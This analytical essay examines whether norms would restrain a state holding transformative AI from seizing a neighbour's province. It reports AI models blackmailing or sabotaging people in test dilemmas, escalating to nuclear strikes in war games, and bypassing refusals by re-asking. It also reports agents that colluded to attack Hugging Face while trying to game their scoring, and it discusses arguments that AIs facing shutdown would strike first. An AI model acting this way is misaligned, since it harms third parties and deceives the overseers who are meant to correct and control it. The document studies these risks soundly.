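In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly (2019) showed how large the problem can be by generating pairs of unrelated random maps. A standard test should find a significant relationship between such maps about 5 per cent of the time by chance. It found one about 20 per cent of the time when the similarity between places faded out over a tenth of the map's width, and almost half the time when it faded out over three tenths. Kelly then re-examined 27 well-known studies of historical persistence, and only about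 a quarter of the results held up against random maps of this kind. In *Understanding Persistence*, a later paper on 25 studies, Kelly found that controlling for broad geographical trends typically more than halved the effects.

The most recent version, *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024), applied a stricter correction to 30 studies. In half of the original regressions, the probability of getting so strong a result by chance alone had been 0.2 per cent or less. After the correction, only two studies stayed significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and two more at 10 per cent.

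The paper also reports a milder check, which adds simple controls for regional patterns. The slave trade result passed comfortably, but the climate result did not. For climate, the probability of so strong a result arising by chance rose from about 1 per cent in the original regression to 28 per cent with the added controls.

An effect can be real even if it fails such a test. Conley and Kelly say that the legacies of history may be very large or trivial, and that the available data are not enough to tell which. They also tested only one regression from each study, and other evidence in the same study may be stronger. For example, Giuliano and Nunn compared children of immigrants who lived in the same American city but whose families came from different countries. This removes the effect of present-day surroundings, though the countries of origin still resemble their neighbours.

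Comparing people across a border does not solve the problem, because in Kelly's simulations comparisons across an imaginary border produced false results even more often than ordinary comparisons. Becker and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They repeated their analysis with the Habsburg border moved to places where it had never been, and the effect disappeared. The German study is less exposed to Kelly's criticism because its main finding is a change over time in the same two populations, but it covers only one country.

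A second dispute about the climate study concerns its computer code. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the code with the published description and counted 26 mistakes. For example, the data counted some children under five as not speaking their traditional language, although the census had not asked about children that young. With the mistakes corrected where possible, 9 of the 17 main estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

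In *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, a reply to an earlier draft of the critique, Giuliano and Nunn (2024) said that most of these were disagreements about whom to include and that their conclusions held either way. They accepted that about 1,000 couples in the marriage data were not married, but found that leaving them out changed almost nothing. They also objected to a proposal to drop everyone outside metropolitan areas, which would remove most Native Americans from the sample. When they tried it, some of their estimates weakened considerably. In the journal version of the critique, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) still report several inconsistencies.

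The theory behind the climate study is still plausible, but the evidence is too fragile to support a forecast about A. The African and Habsburg findings also deserve less confidence than their original statistics suggest. The experiments do not have this problem because they assign people to conditions at random, but they last an hour or two and mostly involve students.

### Diplomats, officers and leaders

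Few of these studies tested people who make foreign policy, and those that did gave mixed results. For *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues recruited 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience. Each played a one-off game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so a purely self-interested player would accept any offer. The leaders refused low offers more often than students and members of the public did. Experience evidently had not made them purely self-interested, but it had made them demanding more than generous.

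Working in an international organisation may also change people less than its founders hope. In *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few via International Socialization* (2005), Liesbet Hooghe used surveys of senior officials at the European Commission. Many supported its international outlook, but their earlier experience in their own countries explained this support better than their time at the Commission did. If that is typical, fifteen years of a joint border commission would shape A's officers less than their own military academy did.

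Important decisions also get more thought than the choices in most experiments. Peysakhovich and Rand gave participants three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Among the 31 people who solved all three, earlier practice had no significant effect on generosity. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that practice changes people's first reactions, which careful thought can override. A joint test by 21 laboratories, reported by Bouwmeester and colleagues in 2017, cast doubt on the wider theory behind this conclusion. In that test, making people decide quickly did not make them more generous overall.

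Still, the distinction is useful for B. Habit probably has the most influence on small decisions that nobody reviews, such as whether a patrol turns back at the river or an officer telephones a counterpart before an exercise. Such decisions can prevent an accidental war. Habit is likely to matter much less in a decision to seize the province, because people whose job is to compare the gains with the risks would spend months planning it.

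Turnover could erode even the small habits. Suppose new officials arrive every four years and each group keeps 80 per cent of the restraint it finds. After twenty years, about a third of the original restraint would be left. If the province became so tempting that each group kept only half, about 3 per cent would be left. But most of the staff at the start of a fast transition would still be the old ones, so this erosion would matter more to a treaty that has to last for decades afterwards.

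Leaders can change much faster than ministries. A new president can replace the defence minister and the top generals within weeks, and newcomers who arrive together have nobody to learn the old habits from. People can also break agreements they made themselves, as Sherman and Terry did when they fought the Sioux after signing the treaty with them.

Officials' habits of cooperation restrain leaders only as long as leaders need officials to carry out their orders. If country A still needs thousands of officers to move an army across the border, reluctant officers could delay the operation or expose it. If A's AI systems can plan and run the operation with a few dozen people, the president can choose people who are willing to go ahead.

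## Would AI systems carry human norms into their own conduct?

If AI systems do the work of A's reluctant officers, B's safety may depend on whether the systems are reluctant too. They learn from human writing, so they will almost certainly know that A signed a treaty and that most people think unprovoked invasion is wrong. A system might also state the norm, for example by telling a minister that A ought to respect the border. But to protect B, it would have to act on the norm under pressure, when A's leaders have told it to plan the seizure in breach of the treaty. Researchers have tested whether AI systems know norms, state them and act on them, but their tests of action under pressure have mostly used games.

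### How norms get into AI systems

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The collection includes the UN Charter and the Geneva Conventions, but also generals' memoirs, war-game manuals and thrillers. A model learns to continue any of them, so its conduct depends partly on which kind of text its situation resembles. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think an earlier Claude model sometimes behaved badly in invented dilemmas because it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories often do. No history book describes a country that gained transformative AI, so a system advising A might draw on stories about empires or rogue machines.

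Developers then train the model further, and some write down principles for it to follow. Anthropic, for example, uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to train its general-access models. The constitution asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions, and gives the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. It also asks Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately.

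That is close to what B needs, but the system might treat A's seizure of one province as ordinary foreign policy. A's armed forces might also use a specialised model with different principles. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a set of principles before the usual training in good behaviour. Models with the same later training could adopt different values, depending on which principles they had read about first. So written principles can shape a model's values, but this gives influence to whoever writes them.

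The people who write an AI system's principles can also change them. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi argues that it is far too early for Anthropic to make the document hard to amend, because circumstances will change rapidly. This is sensible advice for a company that may have made mistakes, but a principle that A's leaders can amend whenever it becomes inconvenient would give B little protection.

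Instructions are even easier to change. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, notes that the constitution ranks whom Claude should heed, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that deploy it, then its users. Businesses give their instructions in a system prompt, which the model reads before each conversation. According to Lawfare, these prompts can change rapidly, and most AI companies keep them private. A's parliament could require military systems to obey treaties, an idea that a later section examines. But if A's president can quietly replace the prompt, B may not learn of the change until troops cross the border.

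### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Nobody can train a system on the situation A will be in, so it matters whether training in one setting changes behaviour in another. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with invented scenarios in which a Claude model could pursue a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials. The researchers then trained copies of this model on different material.

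| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in very similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss the ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More refusals with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test. This is surprising because, in the training conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, whereas in the test the model itself had to act. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

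Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail in a related experiment from 65 to 19 per cent, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through a further stage of training that rewarded good answers.

This research is unusual because it measures all three things B cares about. It tested what models knew with factual questions about the constitution, what values they stated with open-ended questions, and how they acted with the blackmail scenario. Models that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, so they were probably not just reciting. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and they misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A ministry could therefore unintentionally weaken the effect of the training by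 giving its system a new name and role.

The obvious method, training on dilemmas like those in the test, carried over much less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues claim that better methods exist, and the evidence is fairly good, though they accept that their tests may miss situations in which Claude would do harm. Even the better methods carried good behaviour only from one kind of written dilemma to another. Those dilemmas are much more alike than advising someone on a copyright dispute and running a military campaign for a state that nobody can resist.

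The failure of the obvious method also makes it harder for A's officials to check their own system. Suppose they write a hundred scenarios about treaties, find that the system breaks the treaty in twenty, and train it until it breaks none. The training might have fixed the problem, but it might instead have left the problem in place and removed the officials' only way of noticing it.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests also training AI systems on much stranger decisions, such as whether to evade human control and how to run the world if the opportunity arises. This would at least bring training closer to the conditions that matter, but it could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

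### AI leaders in a nuclear crisis

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or diplomatic decision-makers. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with twelve newer models.

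Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer and more elaborate games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and could lie.

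In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The models differed in how far they escalated.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with threats of all-out nuclear attack, or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

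The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. The game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one to imitate accidents, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Gemini deliberately chose its one all-out war. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games, so some of the tactical strikes may also have been unintended.

The models mostly gave practical reasons for using nuclear weapons. They argued that backing down would invite challenges elsewhere, that a stronger threat would force the opponent to retreat, or that an opportunity was closing. In every game about a shift in power, a model argued for acting before the balance changed, which is Fearon's logic of preventive war. This is worrying if AI systems advise both A and B. But Payne's instructions for those games told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, so part of the argument came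 from the instructions.

The list included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model made any of them in 21 games. The mildest move any model chose was a return to the starting position, at 6.9 per cent of choices. If A's and B's negotiators relied on such systems, they might not hear that a small compromise was worth trying.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a race towards transformative AI would give both states a strong sense of a deadline, and a system that seemed cautious in ordinary times might behave differently during one.

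Some human norms influenced the models' play. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets even when it was about to lose, which is roughly what the laws of war require of conventional attacks. Gemini, by contrast, threatened to destroy cities. All three models treated all-out nuclear war as a special threshold, but the human taboo starts much lower, at the first use of a nuclear weapon. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains people, or that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks because leaders have never faced enough pressure to break it.

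### An opponent that cannot hit back

Payne's players could destroy each other, whereas B cannot retaliate against A. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested a case closer to B's. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the final round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. In one version, Alpha was so far ahead that it would win without launching them.

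Even in that version, four models (GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) launched in all 30 English-language trials. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. But Opus launched in 90 per cent of trials when Alpha was losing badly and had no other way to win. In this it resembles the governments that followed the rules of war when those rules did little to hinder them.

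Sonnet's restraint depended on details that should not matter. In the version where Alpha was already winning, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of trials when the prompt was in English and in none when the same prompt was in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of trials when told to write out its analysis in English and in 37 per cent when told to use Japanese. The 93 per cent rate was more than twice the original 40 per cent, although the instruction to use English had no ethical content.

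Sonnet had learned the relevant moral ideas, but its reasoning did not always mention them. In the original English trials, it launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning mentioned something like civilians or genocide, and in 11 of the 17 where its reasoning did not. Touchent notes that this does not prove causation, since the model may mention civilians because it is already less likely to launch. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, which may be why the model's reasoning in Japanese included such ideas. However, the models that nearly always launched in English also did so in Japanese.

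Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so the test presented the decision as a move in a board game. There, the models did not follow the norm they had stated. A defender of the models could fairly reply that nobody dies in a board game and that the prompt told them to win. But real military planning also involves abstract maps, code names and instructions to win. A's staff could easily describe the seizure of the province without mentioning the people who live there.

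*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland, which resembles the border province case more closely than nuclear war does. All eight escalated more when the scenario framed the dispute as a chance to gain territory by coercion. Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, had the highest escalation score but told few detectable lies. A system can therefore follow the norm of honesty while breaking the norm against coercion. For example, it might tell its own leaders exactly how it planned to take the province.

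### What a simulation shows about real decisions

A later and much larger test found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, with real countries in the leading role. Each model answered every version of each scenario five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In crises, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers. Threats of nuclear force were more common, ranging from 8 to 22 per cent of answers across the models.

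GPT-5.2 took part in all three nuclear studies, so the choice of model can't explain the whole difference. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games, and an average game involved about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would contain at least one, half the share Payne observed. The rest probably comes from how each side responded to the other's threats, and from rules that always produced a winner.

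Jensen and colleagues measured what models recommend when asked, while Payne measured how models act over the course of a contest, though only in a game. Jensen's test therefore neither contradicts nor replicates Payne's result, because no model in it had to respond to an opponent. Rivera, Xu and Payne all found that models tend to escalate when they play out a conflict over several turns.

Jensen and colleagues also asked models whether a state should cooperate with agreements that limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined about 70 per cent of the time, while ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in more than half of their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in a crisis, yet declined to cooperate more often than most of the others. But the models could only answer yes or no. When the researchers allowed other suggestions in a sample of these cases,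 the models made one in 14 of 24 answers, and every suggestion was some form of conditional cooperation, which is how many governments approach arms control.

The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and in 24 per cent some runs chose a nuclear threat or strike while others did not. Determined leaders can therefore get around a system's refusals by asking again. If A's system refuses to plan the seizure 80 per cent of the time, a minister who asks five separate times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one plan.

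None of this shows what AI would do in a real war. The scenarios were short or invented, the companies have since released newer models, and neither Payne nor Jensen compared the models with people facing the same choices. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so AI is more likely to influence such decisions through advice than to make them.

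However, a simulation may be more realistic for a language model than for a general. A general in a war game knows that nobody will die, whereas a model receives text in both war games and real crises and may have no reliable way to tell them apart. It could behave better in a real crisis if it recognises that lives are at stake, or worse if it has learned to behave well in tests. B cannot easily find out which it will do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no method yet exists for verifying that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

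### Conventions among AI agents

If states A and B both use many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), most contact between the two states might be between machines. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied whether such agents develop shared habits of their own. They put 24 copies of a model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each member of a pair picked one of ten letters, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds but no information that it belonged to a group.

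The groups soon settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took no more than about 15 rounds per agent, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than others even when individual agents showed no initial preference. Testing one agent alone would therefore not reveal which convention a large group would adopt.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. The lowest figure came from groups of 48, where it amounted to a single agent. One model abandoned its less favoured letter without any outside pressure. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

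A letter has no moral content, and no agent gains by using a different letter from everyone else. The experiment therefore measures whether agents follow a convention when they have no reason to break it, as in the imaginary firm where workers kept up their effort because others did. Such conventions should be the easiest to preserve, but some in the experiment were fragile. If A's and B's patrol drones shared a signal for turning back at the river, a few faulty or hostile machines might be able to change what it meant. However, the groups consisted of identical copies, and a mixture of different models could be harder to shift to a new convention.

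### When many agents ignored a limit

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

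The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task, and they joined in anyway. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They were looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring and hoped the attack would reveal how it worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Similarly, a system that wanted to complete its task for A could threaten B without any hostility towards B.

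The agents also cooperated well with one another. They developed shared rules for pausing work, vetoing it and deciding who was responsible for it, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This cooperation did not protect Hugging Face, and cooperative norms among A's agents might make them better at invading B.

This is the best evidence here about how AI systems act, because the agents attacked a real company's computers, but it is one incident at one company. Most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and those that found the message board usually had an impossible task and were already trying to cheat. METR also had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the enormous records, and it says these tools are often unreliable.

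At least one agent refused to take part and called the plan malicious, according to a passage quoted in an online discussion of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. Its refusal did not stop the attack. A human officer who refuses an order can sometimes delay an operation, because a replacement needs years of training and may share the officer's doubts. If one of A's systems refused to help seize the province, A could start another copy and ask again.

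## Would the strongest actors still gain from keeping the old rules?

If state A can replace any AI system that refuses an order to harm state B, B would be safer if A had nothing to gain by giving that order. Likewise, if any actor becomes strong enough to ignore the rules, others would be safer if it had nothing to gain by breaking them. If people still govern A, B's safety may depend on what A's rulers need from everyone else. If AI systems come to act for themselves, people's safety may depend on whether those systems benefit from respecting human law.

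### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that people worry too much about whether future AI will share human values and too little about whether it will share human law. He developed the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who expected disaster if a powerful AI had the wrong values.

1. Strangers keep the peace through trade, contracts, law and treaties. To use these, they must know what behaviour to expect and be able to understand one another, but they don't need to want the same things.
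2. These methods work because people can make commitments and monitor important acts, which AI systems could also do.
3. There will be many capable AI systems with different aims, so they will need law to settle their own disputes.
4. They will use the same law in their dealings with people.
5. An AI that robs people therefore weakens a law that protects it from other AIs.

If all this holds, people could be safe even after their work loses its value. Hanson compares them to people choosing a foreign country to retire in, who mainly need the locals to respect the property of foreign retirees. With secure property rights, modest savings could support a family for generations.

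The first two premises are plausible, although strangers who trade peacefully today also share a human reluctance to kill. The third is less certain. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) think the first AI with human-level abilities might be a single actor even if it ran as millions of copies, as long as the copies had the same goals and could coordinate. Such an AI would have nobody of comparable strength to make peace with, so it would not need a law for that purpose.

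### Could AIs agree on a law that leaves people out?

The last two premises depend on why law restrains strong actors. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, at first doubted Hanson's argument and later partly accepted it. She describes law as a promise by nearly everyone to side with whoever is being robbed, so a strong member of the group could beat one neighbour but not that neighbour and everyone else.

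Grace gives two reasons why the promise might hold among AIs as well as among people. First, anyone who wants to break it has to recruit a majority, and anyone they approach might report the plot. Second, once a majority has robbed one minority, its members have to worry about being in the next minority to be robbed.

Suppose people own 5 per cent of all property and equally rich AIs own the rest. Taking everything from people would make each AI about 5 per cent richer. If doing so also set a precedent that gave each AI more than a 5 per cent chance of losing everything later, an AI that wanted as much property as possible would leave people alone. If people owned only 0.1 per cent, that chance would only need to exceed 0.1 per cent. People might therefore be safer as a small and fairly poor minority, which fits Hanson's comparison with retirement.

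But people and AIs are obviously different, so robbing people might give the AIs little evidence about who would be robbed next. The AIs could treat it as a special case and adopt a new law that protects only AIs. They would also find it easier to organise, because each could guess which side the others would take without asking. A legal order can exclude a group and still work for its members. American settlers, for example, kept property fairly secure among themselves while their government took the Black Hills from the Sioux.

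A further difficulty is that compassion may stop people from robbing the weak, and AIs may not have it. To separate the effect of law from that of compassion, Grace suggests looking at groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals or hated minorities. Grace has not studied this closely but has the impression that these groups usually fare much better than they would without law. The nineteenth-century cases are less encouraging.

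Hanson and Grace both recommend blurring the line between people and AIs. *Seek Peace, Not Values* suggests that people and AIs should live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and should use the same institutions for every kind of dispute. This seems sensible, but it doesn't help against a single AI that is stronger than everyone else combined. Grace accepts that such an AI would not need to worry about the law. A handful of very strong AIs would also find it easier to conspire than millions would.

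The same reasoning applies to states. If several states have advanced AI, each relies on the rule against conquest for protection from the others, and A weakens that rule by seizing B's province. But the strong states could quietly agree that the rule covers only states with advanced AI. This would be harder if many states had AI of varying quality, because there would be no obvious cutoff.

### Contracts between people and AI systems

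Today's law treats AI systems as property. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that this makes violent conflict between people and AI systems more likely. If an AI's goals differ somewhat from its owner's, the owner will want to retrain it or switch it off, and the police and courts will back the owner. An AI that can plan will expect this, which gives it a reason to strike first. Threatening to punish it would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

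The model is a game that people and AIs play only once. Attacks by people include shutting an AI down or changing its goals, and attacks by AIs include anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

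This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. People would still make them work, but under better conditions. Suppose the AIs then get 1,500 by obeying, rather than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and people get 3,500, rather than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Both sides gain, but only because people have more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AIs enough to obey and still keep more than 3,000. The AIs would also have little reason to trust the promise, since people would gain by withdrawing it.

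Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce smaller bargains, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has a total of 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

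In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked whether reputation could serve the same purpose as contract law. Salib replied that reputation works well among people who deal with one another often, but that a large economy of strangers needs law. Without property rights, an AI's owner could also take whatever the AI earned.

The count of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting. With enough discounting, no number of trades would make trading better than attacking, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. With a discount factor of δ from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, the whole series is worth 3,000, and attacking is better.

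With one trade a day, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing next year's trade about 20 per cent less than today's. A calm and patient AI might do that. But if the relationship is expected to last only a year, as in the earlier fast-transition example, all future trade is worth about 1,100, so the AI attacks. Trade could become more valuable as the economy grows, but so would the property that an attacker could seize.

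Even if trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to expect the other to trade. If trade is worth 6,000 in total, an AI should trade only if it thinks people are at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs rights early, while people could still easily dominate them, as evidence that people intend to keep their side of the bargain. But an AI's good behaviour while it is weak is much poorer evidence of what it will do later. This is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest described for states.

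### What people could still offer

Trade also requires people to have something that AIs want. People might, even if AIs were better at every job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour would give up $500 of earnings by doing it herself, so she gains by paying an accountant $300. Economists call this the accountant's comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, because controlling robots to do it would use chips it needs for something else.

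A very capable AI might hire people for this reason, but the wage might not be enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that much depends on what the AI is short of. People need energy to survive, but not advanced chips, so an AI that was mainly short of energy could do better by taking the power stations and letting people starve. Hanson gives the example of horses, most of which were no longer worth the cost of keeping once cars had replaced them.

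Even when comparative advantage makes trading with people profitable, robbing them can be more profitable. Suppose a person's work is worth 10 a year to an AI, which pays 4 for it and gains 6. If the land and energy that this person uses would be worth 15 a year to the AI, it gains 9 more by taking them. Trade is then the better choice for the AI only if fighting would cost it more than 9 a year. The Sioux were in this position after the discovery of gold, when Americans wanted their land more than their trade.

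Salib and Goldstein think fighting would remain risky and destructive for longer than most people expect. For it to be worthwhile, an AI would have to win quickly, with almost no risk, and without losing valuable resources. People could threaten to wreck the world's production of advanced chips if they were about to lose, which would hurt AIs more than people. That might deter an AI that could not first stop them from carrying out the threat. But an AI strong enough to stop them would be too powerful for contracts to help, and Salib and Goldstein say that rights would make no difference to it.

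The length of the middle stage, when AIs are roughly as strong as people, matters a great deal. If it lasts thirty years, trade has time to become valuable and both sides can learn what to expect. If it lasts six months, few courts will have heard a case. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs with rights to improve their own abilities without human oversight, which could lengthen the stage. But that rule would not stop companies or governments from building stronger systems themselves.

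### When rulers no longer need the public

Even if people keep control of AI, rulers might lose their reasons to look after everyone else. *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) asks whether the recent spread of democracy will last. For most of the history of states, dictatorship was normal. A few small states had democratic features, but tended to lose them as they grew or came under the influence of larger states. Garfinkel mentions the small bowls that archaeologists keep finding around the ancient city of Uruk. Many suspect that the bowls held grain rations for forced labourers.

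Industrialisation is one explanation for the spread of voting rights. Factories needed skilled and willing workers, who could demand the vote and other concessions in return. Automation might reverse this. Employers and governments would have less to fear from a strike, and people without wages would have more reason to vote for heavy taxes on the rich. The rich would then have more reason to oppose democracy.

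*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. But the systems also serve people because they can't run without human participation. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, so a government that wants revenue has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated.

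AI could make states less dependent on their citizens. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Machines could replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. AI systems could draft and interpret laws that have become too complicated for most people to follow. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each government might hand over a little more to AI for fear that rivals will move faster. Elections could continue but have less and less influence on what the state does.

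Oil-rich states offer some evidence. E-International Relations describes the standard argument that rulers who don't need to tax their citizens face less pressure to represent them and can buy their loyalty instead, but it also cites a study that casts doubt on this (Smith and Waldner, 2021). Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, perhaps because it was a democracy before it found any. Today's democracies would also have their institutions in place before AI supplied most of their revenue.

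Being needed can also make people worse off. Samuels and Thomson argue in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* that landowners traditionally opposed democracy because they relied on repression to control farm workers, and that they had less reason to oppose it once machines reduced the demand for those workers. By the same logic, a ruler who did not need people's work would have less reason to force them to work. But many farm workers could move to towns where other employers wanted them, and people may have no comparable option if AI can do nearly every job.

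*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual account also assumes uninterrupted technical progress while people lose influence. Large-scale unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence both voters and the government. Which happens first probably depends on how quickly people notice their loss of influence, and they might not notice if they were also getting richer.

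### From a weaker public to a broken treaty

The same loss of leverage could affect A's treaty with B, because much of the harm a breach would do to A's rulers depends on how other people react. Voters may object to casualties and higher taxes. Companies may object to losing customers and suppliers in B. Officials may leak or delay the plan, and judges may rule against it.

AI could weaken each of these deterrents. A war fought by machines would kill few of A's citizens, and a government that lives on AI profits would not need to raise their taxes to pay for it. A's companies could use AI to make what they now buy from B, which would remove a fairly well-supported reason for peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. A judge's ruling would have little force if the army consisted of machines that obeyed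 only the president, though even human soldiers did not save the Cherokee when the Supreme Court ruled in the tribe's favour.

These changes might not be visible for some time. Suppose A's rulers would gain 7 by seizing the province but lose 12 through the trouble it would cause at home and in trade, so they leave it alone. If AI then reduces that loss by 10 per cent a year, the loss is still just above 7 after five years and falls to 6.4 in the sixth. A's compliance would look perfect for five years while B became steadily less safe.

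But the public sometimes wants to break treaties. American miners and settlers pushed their government to break its promises to the Sioux, and a president who did not need their votes might have found it easier to refuse. If A's citizens want the minerals in B's province, B might be safer with a ruler in A who can ignore them. So when the public loses leverage, a breach doesn't always become more likely, but the outcome depends more on what a few people want, and fewer people could stop them.

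### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree that AI will transform society so quickly. They expect the change to take decades, as it did with electricity and the internet. They distinguish improving AI methods from building useful products and from getting those products adopted. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI and to spend much of their working time supervising it.

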